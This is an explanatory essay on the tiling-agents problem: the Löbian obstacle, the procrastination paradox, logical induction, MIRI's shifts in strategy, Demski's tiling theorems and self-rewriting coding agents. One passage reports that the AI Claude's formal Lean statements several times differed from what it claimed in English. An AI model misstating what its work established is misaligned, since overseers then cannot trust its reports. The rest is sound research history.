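For any particular n, ordinary arithmetic can check whether n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no n does, so each theory Tₙ proves that the next one, Tₙ₊₁, is consistent. But ordinary arithmetic can't prove for all n at once that n encodes no such proof, so an agent can approve its next successor without having a general proof that the series will continue.

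It isn't obvious that these systems are consistent. Fallenstein's argument starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that encodes a contradiction, and the additional axiom of Tₙ adds nothing, so Tₙ is just ordinary arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ adds the statement that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds the same statement about Tₙ₋₁, and the chain reaches T₀ after finitely many steps. ZFC can prove all of these systems consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. T₀ is therefore consistent as long as ZFC is, and the same follows for the later systems.

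Knowing that the successor's system is consistent is enough to trust its proof of any statement that a single checkable counterexample would refute. An example is "the world is not destroyed at any time", provided a computer could check each moment. If this were false, the world would be destroyed at some particular moment, and the successor's system could verify that by calculation, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved the statement.

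Fallenstein and Soares showed how to put a target theorem into this form. They replaced expected utility with a sum over time steps, giving later steps less weight so that the weights have a finite total. To test whether action a is at least as good as the fallback, one adds up a finite number of initial steps for each, then assumes the best possible result at every later step for action a and the worst for the fallback. If action a is worse, it will score lower even under these assumptions once enough steps are included, and this is the counterexample. The method requires computable utilities and weights.

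A Botworld game of fixed length meets the requirement even without discounting, if the parent assigns rational probabilities to finitely many possible starting positions. Both sides of the target theorem are then numbers that a computer could in principle calculate. In such a game, Fallenstein's sequence can replace (4).

Later work in logic suggests that this approach can't go much further. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reviews what is known about sequences like Fallenstein's. A computer can also list an infinite sequence in which each system proves that the next is 1-consistent. This guarantees that the next system's theorems of the form "for every k there is an l such that …" are true, where a computer can check each pair of numbers. An earlier theorem by Pakhomov and Walsh rules out any such sequence for 2-consistency, the next level up. Łełyk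 and Walsh found that some sequences exist at this level if they don't have to be ones a computer can list, but an agent would have difficulty using one.

Another idea of Fallenstein's, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same proof system. The system has an extra symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number, and each agent must prove that its action is safe for κ steps. If the successor has proved its own action safe for κ steps, the parent may conclude, provided κ is greater than 0, that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the parent's own step gives the κ steps that the parent must prove safe. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the parent concludes something slightly weaker than what the successor proved.

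The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. They are vacuously true at κ = 0, and their truth at each higher value follows from their truth at the value below. The result therefore holds for any finite number of steps. But the system can never prove that κ is greater than 0, because it would then prove its own consistency. The method suits goals that require avoiding harm at every step. Like Fallenstein's sequence, it doesn't help with a goal that the agent only has to achieve eventually.

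Nik Weaver, a mathematician who attended the December workshop, proposed changing what an agent may act on. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) adds a predicate "assertible" to arithmetic, which roughly means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The resulting system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible. It avoids contradiction because it has no general rule that assertible statements are true and does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. An agent using this system would conclude that its successor's target theorems are assertible, but not that they are true. Its designers would therefore have to let it act on assertibility, and Soares's proof would need a different target theorem.

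### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and be in the same position at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting does no harm. The agent waits, its next version reasons in the same way, and the button never gets pressed. Yudkowsky described this problem, called the procrastination paradox, in another report from the December 2013 workshop.

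Fallenstein and Soares expressed the procrastination paradox in their formalism. Pressing the button is the fallback action and is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the same policy achieves at the next step. The successor's fallback is also worth 1, so the two fallbacks are equal, and the agent is certain to install the successor because it only has to leave itself unchanged. If parent and successor could share a proof system that satisfied (4), the proof would go through and the agent would wait forever. With ZFC, (4) fails, so the agent has no proof in favour of waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore saw the Löbian obstacle as the way the paradox is solved in ZFC, and they required that any solution to the obstacle not bring the paradox back.

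Most of these methods pass this test. An agent that starts with T₇ can put off pressing the button at most seven times. In Fallenstein's sequence, no finite observation can refute the statement that the button will be pressed at some time, so a proof of consistency doesn't justify waiting. With parametric polymorphism, the agent can't rule out that κ is 0, so it has to press the button itself. The earlier sequence, in which every system proves the full soundness of the next, fails the test. If the agents can search through all proofs, each finds a proof that the button will be pressed later, so no agent presses it and every proof's conclusion is false.

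It is less clear how much the paradox matters outside mathematics. In the comments on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one reader objected that the agent's argument has no base case, and that in a finite universe the button would get pressed eventually. Another found it hard to take failures in infinite situations seriously. Someone replied that a person sees immediately that the button must be pressed now, even in the infinite case, so a formalism that misses this has not captured how people reason. According to a later comment, one could probably prove that the agents choose optimally if there is discounting. For example, if pressing now is worth 1 and each delay multiplies the value by 0.9, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent can prove that it should press now.

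## How MIRI moved from proofs to probabilities, and then to other work

Soares's agent acts only on proofs, but MIRI's researchers didn't expect a real AI to work that way. Yudkowsky had said so when he released the 2013 paper. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI's first research agenda, repeated that practical agents would eventually have to reason about smarter successors under logical uncertainty. The agenda illustrates logical uncertainty with a ball that rolls through complicated machinery inside a box. Someone may know exactly how the machinery works and still not know which of two chutes the ball will come out of, because tracing its path would take too long. Standard probability theory can't describe this uncertainty, since it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows.

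The agenda gave two reasons for starting with logic anyway. First, engineers use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. An AI might do the same for its most dangerous decisions, such as rewriting itself, even if it used probabilities for everything else. Second, the difficulties don't disappear outside logic. Fallenstein and Soares had argued in 2014 that the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox matter beyond the formalism they used, and the agenda added that many such obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

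Existing verification methods were not enough for this purpose. In the agenda's example, they might show that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war is a different problem, because it must invent strategies that nobody has listed. Fallenstein and Soares developed this argument in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). In the usual model, an expected utility maximizer works out what its successor will do in each situation, which violates the Vingean principle. A proof can cover all the successor's actions without listing them, so Fallenstein and Soares considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

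The agenda cites Soares's causal-graph report as one of the works that moved the logical models towards probability. The report did so only in part, because its agent proves theorems about expected utility but can't assign a theorem a probability such as 90 percent.

### An attempt to build such an agent

Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar tried to find out how far the theory was from a working program. They used HOL, a family of programs that check proofs in higher-order logic, which allows statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects. In 2015 they published an implementation, in the HOL4 prover, of a version of the principle "if φ is provable, then φ". To get around Löb's theorem, they assumed the existence of a large cardinal, a set so big that the standard axioms can't prove it exists. With this assumption, HOL can prove the soundness of HOL without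 it, so a stronger system again proves the soundness of a weaker one.

They also extended the method to model polymorphism, a relative of Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism. This required an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. They planned to apply the method to an agent in Botworld and have the computer check every detail. Kumar, by then at DeepMind, said in an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had turned out to be a massive undertaking. The team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned what a prototype would take. Kumar suggested that the logical inductor, another MIRI invention, might offer a satisfying solution instead.

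### What a logical inductor can believe about itself

As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Löb's derivation combines two statements that the system accepts into a third. If the first two are each 99 percent certain, the third may be only 98 percent certain, and the derivation fails at the next step, which requires 99 percent. Armstrong's observation removed an objection to self-trust, but it didn't show that any agent would trust itself.

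MIRI's researchers first needed a way for an agent that reasons with probabilities to represent itself. Fallenstein, Christiano and Jessica Taylor found one in reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about the output of any program, including programs that consult the oracle. An agent with such a device can look up what its successor will do, so it avoids the problem the Vingean principle describes.

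*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Soares, Taylor and two colleagues, dropped the oracle. A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as more proofs come in. The paper treats these probabilities as prices at which traders can buy and sell shares. A share in φ pays $1 if φ turns out to be provable. The procedure counts as a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if nobody knows a quick way to predict a very distant digit of π, a good price for "this digit is 7" is about 10 cents until someone has done the calculation.

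From this one requirement the authors derived a form of self-trust. Write Pₙ(φ) for the probability on day n, and let m be a later day. For large enough n, approximately:

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p

Supposing that it will later consider φ more than 70 percent likely, the inductor already considers φ at least about 70 percent likely. It doesn't have to know what it will calculate in the meantime. The soundness schema "if T proves φ, then φ is true" has a similar form, but it requires certainty, and a consistent proof system can't prove it about itself. The exact theorem uses a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one at 70 percent, because a sharp one would cause problems with sentences such as "my price for this sentence tomorrow will be below 50 cents".

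The inductor can also come close to trusting the consistency of its own axioms. As n grows, an inductor based on ordinary arithmetic becomes nearly certain on day n that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than, say, 2ⁿ symbols. The probability it assigns to there being no proof of a contradiction of any length stays below 1, even in the limit.

An agent can trust its future beliefs without trusting a successor's actions. Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI, proved a limited tiling result for an agent that chooses its actions with a logical inductor. Given enough time, the agent expects no gain from handing its next k choices to another algorithm. But k must stay fixed, and the agent must be able to calculate the other algorithm's actions in advance, which excludes any successor smarter than itself. Trust over longer periods requires confidence in every step.

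Learning causes another problem, because a trader who is wrong about an action loses money only if the agent takes that action and sees the result. An agent has rarely rewritten its own code, and a bad rewrite may leave it unable to learn from the mistake.

### MIRI's changes of strategy

In 2017 MIRI began a separate research programme, which Soares described in *2018 Update* (November 2018). He and his colleagues wanted new foundations for optimization that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small corrections used to train neural networks. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to logic, and kept the technical details private. Soares said MIRI was expanding because good engineers could contribute to the new work, whereas the older research needed an unusual kind of mathematician, and because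 machine learning was advancing so fast that MIRI had to move quickly. The older research on agent foundations, which included tiling, continued.

Soares also mentioned that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem" and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." In a fundraising post, MIRI called its other recent public results in the field relatively small compared with this forthcoming paper. Demski and colleagues cite no such paper in their 2025 work on tiling.

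In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They ended the programme partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive. This verdict did not cover agent foundations, and the same update listed Garrabrant's work on the boundary between agent and environment among MIRI's most interesting public research of the year.

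By January 2024 MIRI had become more pessimistic about technical research in general. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Malo Bourgon, by then chief executive, wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now put policy and public communication ahead of research, and aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It parted ways with its agent-foundations team later that year. Soares, now MIRI's president, and Yudkowsky argued for such a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

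### A tiling theorem without proofs

Research on tiling continued elsewhere, mainly through Abram Demski, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. It should therefore be less inclined to restrict its own future choices.

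In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. The tiling proof for this version is short and assumes that utility depends only on the agent's behaviour, not on how the agent arrives at it. Under this assumption, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron gains nothing over one that pretends to solder and then acts as the rewired robot would. Demski and colleagues did not find this result very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision.

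Their main theorem concerns an agent that decides separately for each observation and doesn't know what it will choose in other situations. They prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, under five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: forcing a response by self-modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and then giving that response anyway.
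- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will always choose the action with the highest expected utility, though it doesn't know which action that will be.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination with its present action.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the other response to its own maximization as by fixing the best pair of specific actions now.

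The proof shows that a self-modification is worth no more than the agent's best ordinary action. A self-modification changes only one other response, so by fairness it is worth the same as some pair of specific actions, and therefore no more than the best such pair. By the faith assumption, the best pair is worth no more than acting well now and leaving the other choice to the agent's own procedure. By Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, that is worth the same as the agent's best ordinary action.

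Most of the agent's trust in its future choices comes from the last assumption on the list. Suppose the agent estimates that turning right tomorrow would be worth 8 and turning left 6. The assumption requires it to value "whatever I choose tomorrow" at 8 or more. If it allows for a mistake in tomorrow's calculation and values that choice at only 7, it will want to rewire itself today to turn right. Demski and colleagues compare the requirement to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Löb's theorem rules out the soundness schema that Soares's parent agent needs, but it doesn't rule out this kind of confidence. Still, an agent with limited time to think has no obvious justification for being so confident.

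The theorem also has a narrower scope than Soares's paper. It gives conditions under which an agent is willing to remain unchanged, whereas Soares's parent agent can approve a new and possibly better agent.

Using a logical inductor to give this agent more realistic beliefs raises two problems. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then. The agent would also have to treat its whole list of current probabilities as an observation, but a sentence stating this list is longer than any sentence to which the inductor has yet assigned a probability. Demski and colleagues sketch a fix by Eisenstat for the second problem, but they only conjecture that further conditions would yield a tiling theorem.

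*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to their paper, weakens the faith assumption. If the agent underestimates its own future choice by at most ε, then any preference for self-modification is also at most ε. In the example above, the agent that says 7 instead of 8 would estimate that it gains at most 1 from rewiring itself. The paper then considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and keeps trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often. Under further assumptions about what the agent can learn, the error averages out to zero over time. The average can still be zero after any finite number of disasters, so the result suits an agent that can survive its mistakes.

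Demski has since turned to a simpler setting. According to his 2026 research description, *Abram Demski*, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling something closer to what AI companies do. In his model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and he asks when the first should trust the second. His criterion comes from *Deference Done Better* (2021), in which the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues asked when a person should let an expert choose for them. Roughly, a person should do so if, whatever the options are, they expect the expert's choice to be at least as good as any option they could fix in advance.

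Demski's *What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026) describes two months of work on this with Anson Berns, in which the AI Claude wrote proofs in Lean, a proof checker. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but several times that statement differed considerably from what Claude had said in English. Demski was going through the results by hand before writing them up. He also listed what the mathematical model leaves out, including self-fulfilling predictions.

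### Does trust over many rewrites need proof?

Demski gave up the Löbian approach because he thought probabilistic results could be strong enough and their solutions would look less suspicious. He also thinks expected value describes how agents behave better than a rule that every action must be proven safe. Researchers would still prove things about the whole system, under the most reasonable assumptions they can make, and then examine what happens when those assumptions hold only approximately.

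Fallenstein had made the opposite case in 2013, in an exchange with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning. Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself. If it relied on careful human reasoning, Fallenstein argued, it would either end up with different values or stop early because it couldn't be confident enough in each change. Formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew that could provide enough confidence. To have a 99 percent chance of making a billion independent changes without a fatal error, an agent can allow a risk of only about one in a hundred billion per change.

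Steinhardt found the argument too abstract. He replied that programmers already verify complex software by choosing designs that are easy to check, and that an AI could likewise restrict itself to rewrites it can analyse. Fallenstein answered that such methods trace a particular program's steps. The first AI in a long series can't do this for its millionth descendant, which a much smarter agent will design on principles that nobody yet understands. It has to argue instead that each generation will reason correctly about the next, and that argument runs into the Löbian obstacle.

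Logical induction doesn't provide the confidence Fallenstein demanded. Its self-trust holds in the limit, and the theorem doesn't bound how large an agent's error might be at a given time. But proof also provides that confidence only in part, because it rules out mistakes in reasoning but not in the description of the world. Soares's parent agent can prove that a successor is safe in its causal graph, but if the graph omits a rival robot or a faulty disk, the successor may fail even though the proof is valid.

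### Coding agents that test their rewrites

Programs that rewrite themselves now exist, and they use neither proofs nor tiling theorems. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that directs its work, and has the agent edit that software. The system then runs each new version on programming tasks and uses the scores to choose which version produces the next one.

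Wang and colleagues found that an agent's high score is a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. This measure's correlation with long-term improvement was 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on another, while the two older systems' measures reached between 0.27 and 0.44. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 53.3 and 50 percent for the older systems.

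Schmidhuber co-wrote the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper, and the name refers to his original Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof. The paper shows that perfect knowledge of how well an agent's descendants will do would be enough to imitate the Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent matters, proofs use no resources and every test can start afresh. Under these conditions, a bad rewrite wastes some computing time and the system goes back to another branch. The parent agent in Soares's paper can't go back, because its successor acts in the same world. The parent's proof guarantees a minimum expected result, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates how well its descendants will do, with no guarantee about the worst of them.
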